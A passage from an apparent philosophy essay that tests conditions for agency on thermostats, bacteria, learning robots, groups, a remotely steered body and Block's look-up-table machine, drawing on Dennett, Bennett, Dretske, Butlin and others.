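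4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

We use this strategy on one another constantly, and Dennett points out that it works on much else. We can design better traps for mammals by considering what they know and want to avoid. The strategy also works on birds, fish, insects and even clams. Once a clam believes there is danger, it keeps its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. We can likewise say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough, or advise gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a second-best path, so you can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious.

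Dennett admits that this list mixes serious attributions with metaphors and possibly frauds. But he declines to distinguish things that really have beliefs from things that we merely find it useful to treat as if they did. On his view, anything is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

To show that this does not admit everything, Dennett uses the example of the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett disqualifies it because the strategy gives us no predictive power that we lacked before. We already knew that the lectern would not move, and we chose its belief and desire to fit.

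This excludes the lectern, but it may exclude the thermostat too. An engineer who understands the switch can predict everything the thermostat will do without mentioning beliefs. If the test were whether attributing beliefs helps the person making the prediction, the thermostat would count as a believer for its puzzled owner but not for the engineer, which Dennett agrees would be intolerable.

### Nozick's Martians

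The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point about human beings. Suppose Martians arrive who understand us as well as engineers understand thermostats. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict days ahead what marks will appear on the ticker tape, without treating anyone as having beliefs. Dennett asks whether we would then not be believers from their point of view, so that whether we have beliefs would depend on who was observing us.

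He answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. They might foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But he or countless other people could have placed the order with different movements and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians did not see what these alternatives have in common, they would miss a real pattern, just as someone does not understand an engine without realising that different kinds of spark plug would work in it.

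Dennett then imagines a contest. A woman answers the telephone and repeats what she hears: her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human observer predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction, but only by calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the car's slowing at a junction five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to anyone who had no notion of belief. (Dennett adds that the Martians must have the notion, since they could hardly make predictions or enter contests without regarding themselves as believers.)

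The answer works better for us than for the thermostat. The stockbroker's many ways of placing an order are united by what he is trying to do. A thermostat has only one way to warm the room, so an engineer who describes its switch misses no such pattern. Different thermostats do share a pattern, since a metal coil and an electronic sensor can do the same job, and McCarthy noted that the three beliefs stay the same where the mechanisms differ. But the design stance seems to capture that pattern too. We can say that all thermostats keep a room near the temperature on the dial, as we say that all alarm clocks ring at the set time, without attributing beliefs to them.

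### A thermostat with more to do

Later in the essay, Dennett argues that a thermostat differs from a richer believer because nothing in its workings makes its beliefs about heat. Crediting it with even a few beliefs about heat is therefore too generous. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The most we can say is that it believes that something is too F or too G, and that doing K would help. Its "belief" about a boiler is about that boiler only because someone has connected them.

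Dennett then adds to the thermostat piece by piece. He gives it an eye to recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear to hear people say how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its inner states more connections with the world and with one another, which makes it harder to move the device to a tank or a train without rebuilding it. Eventually its states have, in practice, only one sensible interpretation, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

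Dennett holds that there is "no magic moment" in this series at which real representation begins. Even the simple thermostat represents the world, though in a minimally demanding way. On his view, it differs from us only in degree, but the difference is so great that understanding a thermostat helps very little in understanding a person.

A defender of List's conditions could use this account to explain how limited the thermostat's agency is, but it reverses List's order of explanation. Dennett holds that we first find something whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts, and then interpret some of its inner states as representations because they help regulate that behaviour. McCarthy otherwise agreed with Dennett but thought Dennett's requirements were still too strict. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he suggests that a system might have beliefs without having goals,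 and compares these requirements to starting the number system at two. On List's conditions, such a system could have beliefs but would not be an agent.

### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett agrees with much of what Dennett says but would exclude the thermostat. His argument starts from the fact that chemical explanations of an animal's behaviour are deeper and potentially more precise than explanations in terms of what it thinks and wants. He says we should still sometimes explain behaviour by thoughts and wants because doing so can group together episodes that no chemical explanation groups. Ignorance of the chemistry would be a poor reason, since it would disappear as we learned more.

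Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, illustrates this with a sea creature that has tentacles. We suspect that some of its movements aim at getting food. Suppose we collect those episodes and find that a trace of one chemical, C, in the water always sets them off, and that the creature always responds by waving its tentacles and then bringing them towards its mouth. We can then cover every case, without mentioning food or wanting, by saying that the creature makes this movement whenever it detects C. So we have no use for the claim that it does what it thinks will bring it food.

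An animal may hunt by sight, smell and sound, and may run, dig, swim or keep still as the situation requires. No single kind of stimulus or movement is common to every hunt, but in each situation the animal can do something to get food, and its movements tend to get it. To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that resemble these as far as the animal can tell, such as when an animal snaps at a fly-sized piece of bark. Since we cannot describe what unites the episodes without mentioning food, we are entitled to say that the animal wants food and thinks it knows how to get it. We can also make a new kind of prediction, such as that the animal will go after a particular rabbit somehow.

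The thermostat is like the sea creature. "It does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees" covers exactly the same behaviour as "its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70". Bennett says that when two accounts cover the same behaviour, we should prefer the mechanical one, and the one in terms of beliefs and wants is false.

Bennett's condition depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone has found it, so a realist could adopt it. He makes this clear in reply to Donald Davidson, who took him to mean that an animal could lose its claim to beliefs when we discovered such a mechanism. Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition denies beliefs to a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett accepts this if one kind of stimulus always triggers the catch, but a creature that uses one movement in response to many different clues can still satisfy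 the condition. So the condition excludes some animals, and whether that is chauvinism depends on how simple they are. Bennett thinks thoughtful people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" on learning that one simple mechanism controlled a chameleon's tongue.

### A device with several ways of heating a room

The condition gives a less clear result for a device that can heat a room in several ways. Such a device might have a single thermometer, turn on the boiler at 66 degrees, add an electric heater if the room is no warmer after twenty minutes, and start a heat pump if that fails too. Its outputs vary, but we can still describe it as running through a list of heaters until the temperature reaches 70. Bennett allows a mechanical generalisation to include a few adjustable parameters, so this device probably comes little closer to meeting the condition than the thermostat does.

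A second device has several sensors. It closes a window if it detects a draught, raises the blinds if the sun is out, lights the boiler if there is fuel, and otherwise signals for someone to bring in a heater. The inputs that trigger these actions have little in common except that each is evidence that the action it triggers would warm the room. By Bennett's standard, we have a much better reason to say that this device wants the room to be warm.

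But a critic could build something similar by fixing four simple mechanisms to one board, each with its own sensor and its own response. It would be odd if four devices with no goals made one device with a goal merely by sharing a board. Bennett could reply that the board does only four particular things, rather than whatever the evidence suggests will warm the room. If the evidence favoured a fifth action within its power, the board would do nothing. That is a good reply, but it means that we cannot judge by the number of mechanisms alone. We also have to ask what the device would do in new situations, as Pettit does when he carries his robot into another room.

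### A line or a scale?

Bennett says that his condition is a matter of degree. Under it, talk of beliefs is ruled out where one mechanism explains everything, appropriate where thousands of mechanisms are at work, and "permissible but not very good" in many cases in between. Yet he also insists that some things, including thermostats, "fall right off the bottom end of the scale".

This is consistent, because something that comes in degrees can still be absent altogether, as income is for some people. The condition separates behaviour that a single mechanical generalisation covers from behaviour that needs more than one, and provides a scale for the latter. The line is blurred in practice because Bennett does not say how many parameters a single generalisation may have. This hardly matters for a thermostat with two switching temperatures, but it does for the device that works through a list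 of heaters.

Bennett therefore disagrees with McCarthy and Dennett about where the scale starts. McCarthy puts a stone at zero and a thermostat one step above it. Dennett also puts the thermostat at the low end, as a "degenerate" case. Bennett puts both the stone and the thermostat at zero. His position explains why it seems wrong, and not merely unhelpful, to say that a thermostat wants anything. But List's three conditions do not include the unity condition, so a defender who wants to exclude the thermostat in Bennett's way has to add it, or argue that a state counts as a belief or a goal only if it helps to unify varied behaviour.

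### Thermostats in AI textbooks

Writers on artificial intelligence have mostly been willing to call a thermostat an agent, but they often use the word in a weaker sense. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in an environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. He says any control system can be viewed as an agent, and gives the thermostat two rules: if it is too cold, turn the heating on; if the temperature is OK, turn it off. For him, an *intelligent* agent must also respond in good time to changes, take the initiative and interact with others. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) list the thermostat under "Simple (Uninteresting) Agents" and call its goal delegated.

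David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* lists thermostats as agents alongside worms, dogs, companies and countries. Its first edition, in the section *Agents*, also included the wind, gravity and a lamp, because it defined an agent as anything that acts in an environment. Only "purposive" agents have preferences, and whether to treat something as purposive is a modelling assumption that may or may not be appropriate. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, likewise call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, not a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. They write that one could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this would hardly help anyone understand it.

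These books offer little support for the claim that a thermostat meets List's conditions. A rule that turns on the heating when it is too cold need not involve a separate state that sets a goal, and a lamp plainly has no such state. The books don't count against the claim either, because their vocabulary is meant for designing machines and can be used without settling whether a thermostat really wants anything.

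Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, cite the thermostat as a standard example of the simplest kind of agent in Russell and Norvig's classification, one that follows fixed rules about what it currently senses. But they are interested in the agency involved in human deliberation, so they require more. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely results of different actions, and reliably choose the best. These requirements exclude the thermostat, but they also exclude the robot that stands bottles upright, as far as Pettit describes it.

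Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires an agent to have five elements, including some way of weighing what matters in the present situation. He points out that feedback can explain how a system moves towards a target it already has, but not how one of several possible targets comes to matter. By that standard a thermostat is apparently not an agent, since it has one target and nothing to weigh it against. Pettit, however, allows an agent to have only one goal, so he would need another reason to exclude the thermostat.

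## A bacterium, and whether life or learning is the missing condition

A thermostat is not alive and has never learned anything. Either fact might explain why it seems wrong to call it an agent, and philosophers have proposed conditions of both kinds. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* helps to tell the two explanations apart because it is alive but swims towards food by an inherited mechanism that is not much more flexible than a thermostat's.

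### How E. coli swims towards food

An E. coli cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When the motors at their base all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When one or more motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" into a new, largely random direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that runs lasted about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second.

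The cell cannot steer towards food, but it can change how long it swims before tumbling. Later experiments in Berg's laboratory showed that it in effect compares the concentration of an attractive chemical over the last second or so with the concentration over the previous three seconds. If the concentration has risen, the cell is less likely to tumble. Runs towards higher concentrations therefore last longer, and the cell gradually drifts towards the source.

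The comparison depends on two chemical processes that work at different speeds. Receptors on the cell's surface control a signal that makes the motors turn clockwise. When an attractant binds to the receptors, the signal weakens almost at once and tumbles become rarer. Over the next few seconds, enzymes attach small chemical tags to the receptors, which brings the signal back to its usual level even if the concentration stays high. The tags are a brief record of how much attractant there was a moment ago.

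Nothing in this process records where the cell is. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009) that for the bacterium, the environment amounts to a series of changes in the strength of one variable. Only an observer can see the spatial gradient.

### The three conditions applied to the bacterium

The signal inside the cell is a good candidate for a representational state, since it varies with whether the concentration is rising and guides the cell's movements. It can also mislead the cell. Julius Adler found in the 1960s that E. coli swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, because they bind to the same receptors as useful ones. The table-top robot makes a similar mistake about a fallen bottle, but its state carries much more information than the bacterium's, since it registers an object's position and shape.

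A motivational state is harder to find. No part of the cell corresponds to the thermostat's dial, which we can turn while the temperature stays the same. The cell's tendency to seek food seems to be nothing more than the way its receptors affect its motors. But the robot that tidies a kitchen also has a single goal that never changes. If a fixed goal built into the machinery is enough for the robot, it should be enough for the bacterium.

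The bacterium also does fairly well on Pettit's two kinds of robustness. It can find food in any direction and responds to several sugars and amino acids. Neighbouring cells contain different amounts of the relevant proteins and still find food. But its only method is to tumble less when conditions have been improving. Bennett would presumably say that this one mechanical rule covers all the behaviour and that talk of what the bacterium wants adds nothing. His unity condition therefore excludes both the bacterium and the thermostat, so anyone who wants to count only one of them as an agent needs a different condition.

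### Agency in recent philosophy of biology

Many biologists and philosophers want to count the bacterium as an agent. An overview from the John Templeton Foundation (2023) defines agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment, and treats it as a real and general characteristic of living organisms. The overview begins with a film that David Rogers made in the late 1950s, in which a neutrophil, a human immune cell, crawls after a zigzagging bacterium among red blood cells and engulfs it.

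The film is easy to describe as pursuit and escape, but that does not establish that either cell is an agent. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, ask whether the agency that biologists ascribe to bacteria and plants is real or a useful fiction, and whether explanations that mention it could be replaced by ones that don't. Critics of this practice answer that physiology, development and natural selection already explain the behaviour, and that there is no evidence that talk of agency leads to better experiments. If they are right, biologists may not need the concept. But a realist such as List treats explanatory usefulness only as evidence of agency, so he would still have to look inside the cell to decide whether it is an agent.

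Other writers treat agency as a matter of degree. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, connect it with hierarchical structure, so a system has more agency when it contains more layers of control. This fits the difference between a bacterium and a dog, but it does not obviously separate organisms from machines, because engineers can also build layered control systems. Proposals that do separate them usually appeal to where an organism's goals come from.

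### Self-maintenance as a condition of agency

Barandiaran and colleagues require three things of an agent. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be an active source of its interactions with them (interactional asymmetry), and regulate those interactions by norms of its own (normativity). They test these conditions on several cases:

- A gas in a container fails all three. The container, not the gas, sets its boundary.
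- A cell undergoing passive osmosis is an individual, and the result may be good for it, but it does nothing to bring the osmosis about.
- A person with Parkinson's disease produces the movements of a tremor, but they do not serve any norm of that person's.
- A kitten whose mother warms it benefits by its own norms, but the mother does the acting.
- A bacterium that swims towards food in a way that depends on its metabolism meets all three conditions.

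Barandiaran and colleagues give the asymmetry condition a mathematical form. Let *S* be the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment. Each affects how the other changes:

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

These equations treat the two sides alike, so they do not show which side is acting. In a third equation, Δp = H(S), the system also changes some of the conditions, *p*, under which the two interact, for limited periods. A diver in mid-air has no more control over gravity than someone who has slipped off the same cliff, but the diver's own muscles caused the change from standing on the rock to falling. The paper concedes that the modeller can often choose whether to count something as a condition or as another variable.

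The kitchen robot could pass this test because its motors take it to the spoon, so the case against it rests on the other two conditions. The full definition explains both in terms of self-maintenance. An agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The agent must also adjust how it interacts with the environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. In a bacterium, chemical reactions build the membrane, the membrane keeps the reactions together, and swimming brings in the materials that both need. Food is therefore good for the bacterium regardless of what anyone thinks of it. A spoon on the floor matters only to the robot's owner, because it makes no difference to whether the robot survives.

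The individuality condition is supported by an argument, not merely a preference for living things. If an observer has to decide where a system begins and ends, the observer must already be an individual. If the observer's individuality also depended on an observer, there would be an infinite regress. This shows that some things must be individuals independently of any observer, but not that a robot's boundary depends on one. A robot's parts move together when it rolls across the floor, whether or not anyone is watching.

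The argument about norms is stronger, because it gives a clear sense in which a bacterium can fail by its own standards. But it is unclear whether all of an agent's goals must come from keeping itself going. A hunger striker, for example, deliberately acts against their body's needs. Barandiaran and colleagues can partly accommodate this, because they allow norms to come from habits and other self-sustaining patterns of behaviour as well as from metabolism. The neutrophil in Rogers's film is harder for them to accommodate, because it lives off the body's supplies, its hunting protects the body, and neutrophils often die soon after swallowing their prey.

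Even E. coli fits less neatly than it first seems to. Adler found that mutants unable to digest a particular sugar still swam towards it, so this part of the mechanism works whether or not the cell benefits, although other receptors do respond to the cell's energy supply. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole is an external constraint on the agent. They leave open how to treat adaptive mechanisms, such as reflexes, that operate independently of the rest of the organism. If such mechanisms do not produce actions, some of E. coli's swimming towards sugars is not action.

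### A robot that recharges itself

The self-maintenance account is not chauvinist in principle. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency in the relevant circumstances but not necessary, so a metal machine with the right organisation could qualify.

A domestic robot that drives back to its charger when its battery is low already has some of that organisation. Its computer needs power from the battery, the battery recharges only if the robot reaches the charger, and the robot cannot get there without the computer. The definition applies to a system in relation to a particular interaction, so the robot might count as an agent when it goes to recharge but not when it picks up a spoon. This is strange, because the robot may use the same camera, map and wheels for both.

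One reply is that a bacterium makes and repairs its own parts and the robot does not. This would exclude present-day domestic robots for a principled reason, and would admit a machine that rebuilt itself. It is a better reply than saying that a starved bacterium is dead whereas a robot with a flat battery can be recharged a week later, because laboratories routinely freeze E. coli, which stops its metabolism, and revive it months later.

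The account excludes far fewer systems if the norms can come from outside the system. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) draws on the 2009 conditions to classify AI systems, but it leaves out individuality and takes normativity to mean having goals, even if people set them. Many existing systems then count as agentic to some degree. This may be useful for comparing software, but it removes the features that distinguished the bacterium from the kitchen robot.

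### Self-maintaining groups

If life is not necessary, groups may qualify too. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the 2009 conditions do not mention being alive and argues that this approach can show that some groups and human-machine systems are autonomous agents. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, requires a group agent to be "operationally closed", meaning its processes produce and sustain one another, and "precarious", meaning they would run down without that support.

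A university passes easily. Lecturers need students to teach and administrators to enrol them and pay salaries, and the administrators would soon have no work if teaching and research stopped. John and Jane do not pass if they just agree to paint their house together, because Jane can carry on painting if John is injured. But they might pass if they started a painting company in which John found the customers and Jane did the painting, since neither job could continue for long without the other or a replacement. The company would need its customers, but they would not be part of it, just as the sun is not part of a plant.

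Lewis-Martin also counts the rescuers' human chain on the beach as an agent. List and Pettit exclude it because it has no single system of beliefs and desires, but Lewis-Martin replies that agents need not have minds, that the chain is plainly directed at saving the swimmer, and that it does not matter how long a group lasts. Each person's part depends on the others, because the chain breaks if someone in the middle lets go.

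This may show that the chain is a single system for a few minutes, but not that it meets the full definition of an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's activity to help maintain the processes that make it up. The rescuers hold on to save the swimmer rather than to maintain the chain, which ends when the rescue succeeds. By that standard, the university still qualifies as an agent and the rescuers probably do not, which is closer to List and Pettit's own view.

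Adding self-maintenance to the functionalist conditions would also create a problem for defenders of group agency. A temporary commission of inquiry might gather evidence, reason about it carefully and dissolve itself on schedule. It seems a better candidate for having beliefs and goals than a self-perpetuating club, even though the club does more to keep itself going.

### Burge's primitive agency

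Tyler Burge credits very simple organisms with agency without making self-maintenance part of the definition. In *Primitive agency and natural norms*, Burge (2009) objects to theories that restrict action to creatures with beliefs and intentions. He starts from examples such as swimming, eating and mating, and suggests that an action is coordinated, functional behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its central capacities, not just from one of its subsystems. A paramecium, a single-celled pond organism, acts when it turns its body to bring its gullet towards food, but not when proteins pass through its membrane. A person who shivers or sneezes is usually not acting either.

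Burge's account supports counting simple organisms as agents, but it does not show that they meet List's conditions. For Burge, primitive agents need not represent anything, whereas List requires representational states. Someone could therefore agree with Burge that a paramecium acts and still deny that it has anything like a belief.

The notion of a central capacity is also hard to apply to a single cell. In animals with a central nervous system, we can roughly identify central processes with those the system controls. A paramecium has nothing similar. It has nuclei, but their genes influence nearly everything it does, including the processes Burge wants to exclude. A bacterium does not even have a nucleus. E. coli's swimming moves the whole cell, but one specialised chemical pathway controls it, so it is unclear whether the swimming comes from the whole organism or from a subsystem.

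The kitchen robot does better in this respect, since its processor coordinates its camera, wheels and gripper. If Burge's account excludes the robot, it must be because of the word "functional", which he explains in terms of an organism's survival for mating. That requirement would exclude every machine that does not reproduce, however capable. Burge argues for extending agency to creatures without beliefs, but his examples of primitive agency are all organisms, and restricting agency to organisms would need a further argument. He doesn't intend his account as a strict definition, so it is fairer to say it leaves the robot's status open than to call it chauvinist.

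### Dretske and the bird that learned to eat red pellets

Fred Dretske argued in a 1999 article that purposeful behaviour requires learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates the theory with a bird that comes across some red pellets. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at them, finds them palatable, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. For Dretske, the pecking is an action because an inner state correlates with something in the environment, the bird learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation.

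The last requirement is meant to ensure that the bird acts because of what its state indicates. The coil in a thermostat indicates the temperature, and its movement turns on the heating, but only because a designer knew what the coil indicated and connected it to the heating. The bird's state came to control its behaviour because that state had indicated red pellets in the bird's own past. Dretske's other example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some state that correlates with the season, but it did not learn its response.

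By the same reasoning, E. coli's swimming is not an action. Its chemical tags store a few seconds of memory, but they only reset the receptors and do not change which response follows a rise in concentration. Biologists have reported simple forms of learning in paramecia and amoebas, so Dretske's condition need not exclude every single-celled organism. A spider building its first web would not be acting, however, if it inherited the whole routine.

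Butlin reports that Dennett asked why learning should matter when evolution or design can set up the same connection. A defender of Dretske can answer that natural selection explains why there are bacteria with this wiring, whereas learning explains why this particular bird behaves as it does. That is an argument for requiring learning, but it concerns how a state acquired its role, and List's conditions concern only what role the state has. Butlin suggests that learning might also matter because it makes a system less dependent on what its designers knew, but he accepts that a full justification would need more.

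Dretske's condition should not exclude a machine that learns. If a kitchen robot learned by trial and error where people drop things, its history would resemble the bird's. Yet in 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because something artificial could not be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had earlier discussed learning in artificial neural networks. It would be chauvinist to exclude the robot merely because people built the system that learned, and Dretske's own three requirements give no reason to do so.

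### Learning from consequences

Butlin thinks Dretske's theory admits too much in another way. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. After each guess, the training procedure supplied the correct label and adjusted the network. AlexNet came to output "panda" because one of its inner patterns correlated with pictures of pandas. It therefore meets Dretske's requirements, but Butlin denies that it pursues any goal.

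He contrasts it with systems that learn by reinforcement, where the feedback is a numerical reward and each output affects what the system encounters next. Such a system can learn to do something that brings no immediate reward because it leads to a better position. In one common method, Q-learning, the system estimates the long-term value, Q(s, a), of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of

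R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the system's current estimate for its best option in the state it has just reached. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for binning a spoon and nothing for opening a door. Once it has learned to value binning spoons at 0.5, opening a door that leads to a spoon gives a correction of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, if γ is 0.9 and the robot previously gave the door no value. The robot therefore becomes more likely to open the door because of what it can do on the other side.

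Butlin holds that an agent's behaviour must result from learning that is sensitive to consequences in this way. This condition fits the idea of a goal better than Dretske's original theory does, and it treats animals and machines alike. It also makes agency depend on history. Butlin imagines training a second system to copy a reinforcement learner's choices from labelled examples. The two might behave identically, but only the reinforcement learner would be an agent. He also accepts that an exact replica of a human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent.

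Copying makes the learning condition hard to apply. Suppose a manufacturer trains one kitchen robot by reinforcement and installs its finished program in a thousand others. Butlin counts the original as an agent even after it stops learning, because its past learning still explains what it does. If the copies are not agents, they lack agency only because the learning took place in another machine, since they have the same inner states and abilities as the original. If they are agents, a system can be an agent because of a process it did not go through itself. E. coli inherited its way of swimming from ancestors that selection favoured because swimming that way led them to food, and Butlin allows that selection, as well as learning, can give rise to goals.

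## Puppets, look-up tables and a rigged economy

A copied kitchen robot has the same inner states as the original and differs only in its history. Philosophers have also imagined systems that copy an agent's behaviour without copying its inner states. Pettit (2014) uses two of them to argue that behaving like an agent is not sufficient for being one. One is a body that someone steers from afar, and the other is a machine that looks up all its replies in a table.

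### A body steered from Mars

In a 1983 example, Christopher Peacocke imagines a body that looks human but has no brain. A radio in its skull sends signals from its eyes and ears to a computer on Mars, which sends commands back to its muscles. The body behaves just as a person would, but the computer controls it like a marionette.

The body would pass every test we used on the kitchen robot. If it is reaching for a cup of tea and someone moves the cup, its hand follows. If someone locks the kitchen door, it looks for a key. But nothing in the body represents the cup or sets the goal of drinking tea. If anything does, it is on Mars. We can't even tell from the movements alone what the body is doing. As Block points out, the same movements might be throwing if they have one mental cause and a dance to get ants off if they have another.

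Pettit excludes the marionette by requiring that an agent's own organisation explain why it adapts its behaviour to circumstances in pursuing its goals. List's definition arguably includes this requirement already, since an agent must itself have the representational and motivational states it acts on. A realist therefore doesn't need a special rule about puppets. An interpretivist has more difficulty, because treating the marionette as a rational agent predicts its movements as well as it predicts a person's.

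The radio link alone doesn't rule out agency. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, imagines that someone removes your brain, keeps it alive in a vat, and replaces each severed nerve connection with a wireless one. You would presumably still be an agent, so "within itself" can't mean inside a single skin. The boundary has to include the states that guide the behaviour. If the computer on Mars only runs this body, it is reasonable to treat the two together as one candidate for agency. But if a Martian borrows the body for an afternoon, the body is just the Martian's tool.

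The same reasoning applies to groups. A shell company that signs whatever its owner sends is like the marionette, even if its office is busy. But a firm that keeps its records on another company's servers may still work out for itself what to do.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine controlled entirely from within. The article argues against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. This idea derives from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

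Block imagines that programmers list every conversation people could type in an hour with one party always replying sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way. A tidier version stores a tree, with one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each possible response to that reply, and so on to the end of the hour.

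Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it in the list.

The list would have to be absurdly long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an exchange of 20 words allows 10,000 choices for each word, so there are

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

possible exchanges, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these would be gibberish, but a conversation also contains many sentences. Block considers an estimate that allows for both facts. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The tree is smaller because it needs only one reply to each remark. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, it has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, which is still hopeless.

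Block replies that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he is testing a claim about what intelligence is. His reply is fair and applies equally to List's conditions, which define what an agent is. One could try to exclude the machine by requiring a system to avoid such explosive growth, but Block points out that anyone who adds this requirement concedes that inner workings matter. The requirement might also exclude humans, since our own methods may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful.

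The example can be extended beyond typing. Our senses can distinguish only finitely many stimuli in a given time, so a table could in principle cover everything a person might see, hear and do. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* (2007), describe a body containing a chip that lists what a man called Jones would do in response to every possible sequence of stimuli over 150 years. Philosophers call such a creature Blockhead. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the original machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This may be right about a machine that only types, but Blockhead behaves exactly as Jones would.

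### Does the look-up machine have beliefs and goals?

The look-up machine is not a puppet. Block compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. But that person has to hear the questions, while the machine's programmers never hear them and may have died long ago. If Pettit's requirement that a system be organised within itself only meant that its control was internal, the look-up machine would qualify. To exclude it, he must also require a certain kind of internal organisation.

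If we replace the kitchen robot's program with a table that pairs every possible sequence of camera images with a movement, the robot no longer has a single state that registers the spoon's position. In the ordinary robot, steering and grip both depend on that state, so if we alter it, the robot drives to a different place and reaches for the spoon there. In the robot with the table, a vast number of separate entries send it towards the spoon, and altering one changes only what it does after one exact sequence of images. Its goal is also spread across the entries, so to make it collect crusts and ignore spoons, we would have to rewrite them one at a time.

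The robot's current place in the table depends on what it has seen, so that place could perhaps count as a representation. But the robot has no separate state that sets a goal, so it cannot act on a representation and a goal together. A defender of the three conditions can therefore say that the robot does not meet them, without adding a fourth condition.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give a related explanation. What a person thinks on Tuesday depends on what they thought on Monday and on what has happened since. In a Blockhead, Monday's events determine only which part of the table is used on Tuesday. The contents of that part were already there. They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that tells the cook to turn to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe determines which page the cook turns to but has no effect on what is written there.

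Pelczar thinks this does not matter. Suppose that before your birth a demon wrote down everything you would do in response to every possible stimulus at each stage of your life. You would obviously still have a mind. Pelczar adds that it would make no difference if your brain could not change by itself and the demon had to put it into each new state. This second claim is much less convincing, because a brain that relies on a demon for every change is close to being another marionette.

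Pelczar also argues directly that the Blockhead has beliefs and desires. We think of these as the direct causes of the behaviour that we normally take as evidence for them. According to Pelczar, the direct causes in the brain are the ways its outputs depend on its inputs, and a Blockhead's artificial brain has the same input-output pattern as yours. But we explain people's behaviour by their beliefs partly because a single belief contributes to many different actions. If you believe that the milk is sour, you may leave it out of your tea, warn your sister and add milk to the shopping list. The Blockhead would do all these things too, but a separate entry in its look-up table would produce each one.

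McDermott (2013) defends the machine differently in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Suppose that scientists write a program that models a human mind. A second program could then work out the first one's reply at every point in every possible conversation and store the results in a table. Nobody would have thought of the replies in advance. McDermott argues that the table would just be an optimised version of the original program, so if we credit the original with beliefs, we should credit the table with them too.

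This answers Block's remark that all the cleverness belongs to the programmers, but it does not show that the table keeps the original program's inner states. If someone replaces a program that adds numbers with a list of sums, the answers stay the same but the machine no longer adds. McDermott argues more persuasively that people dismiss the machine too quickly because they think only of the simple search routine and forget the table.

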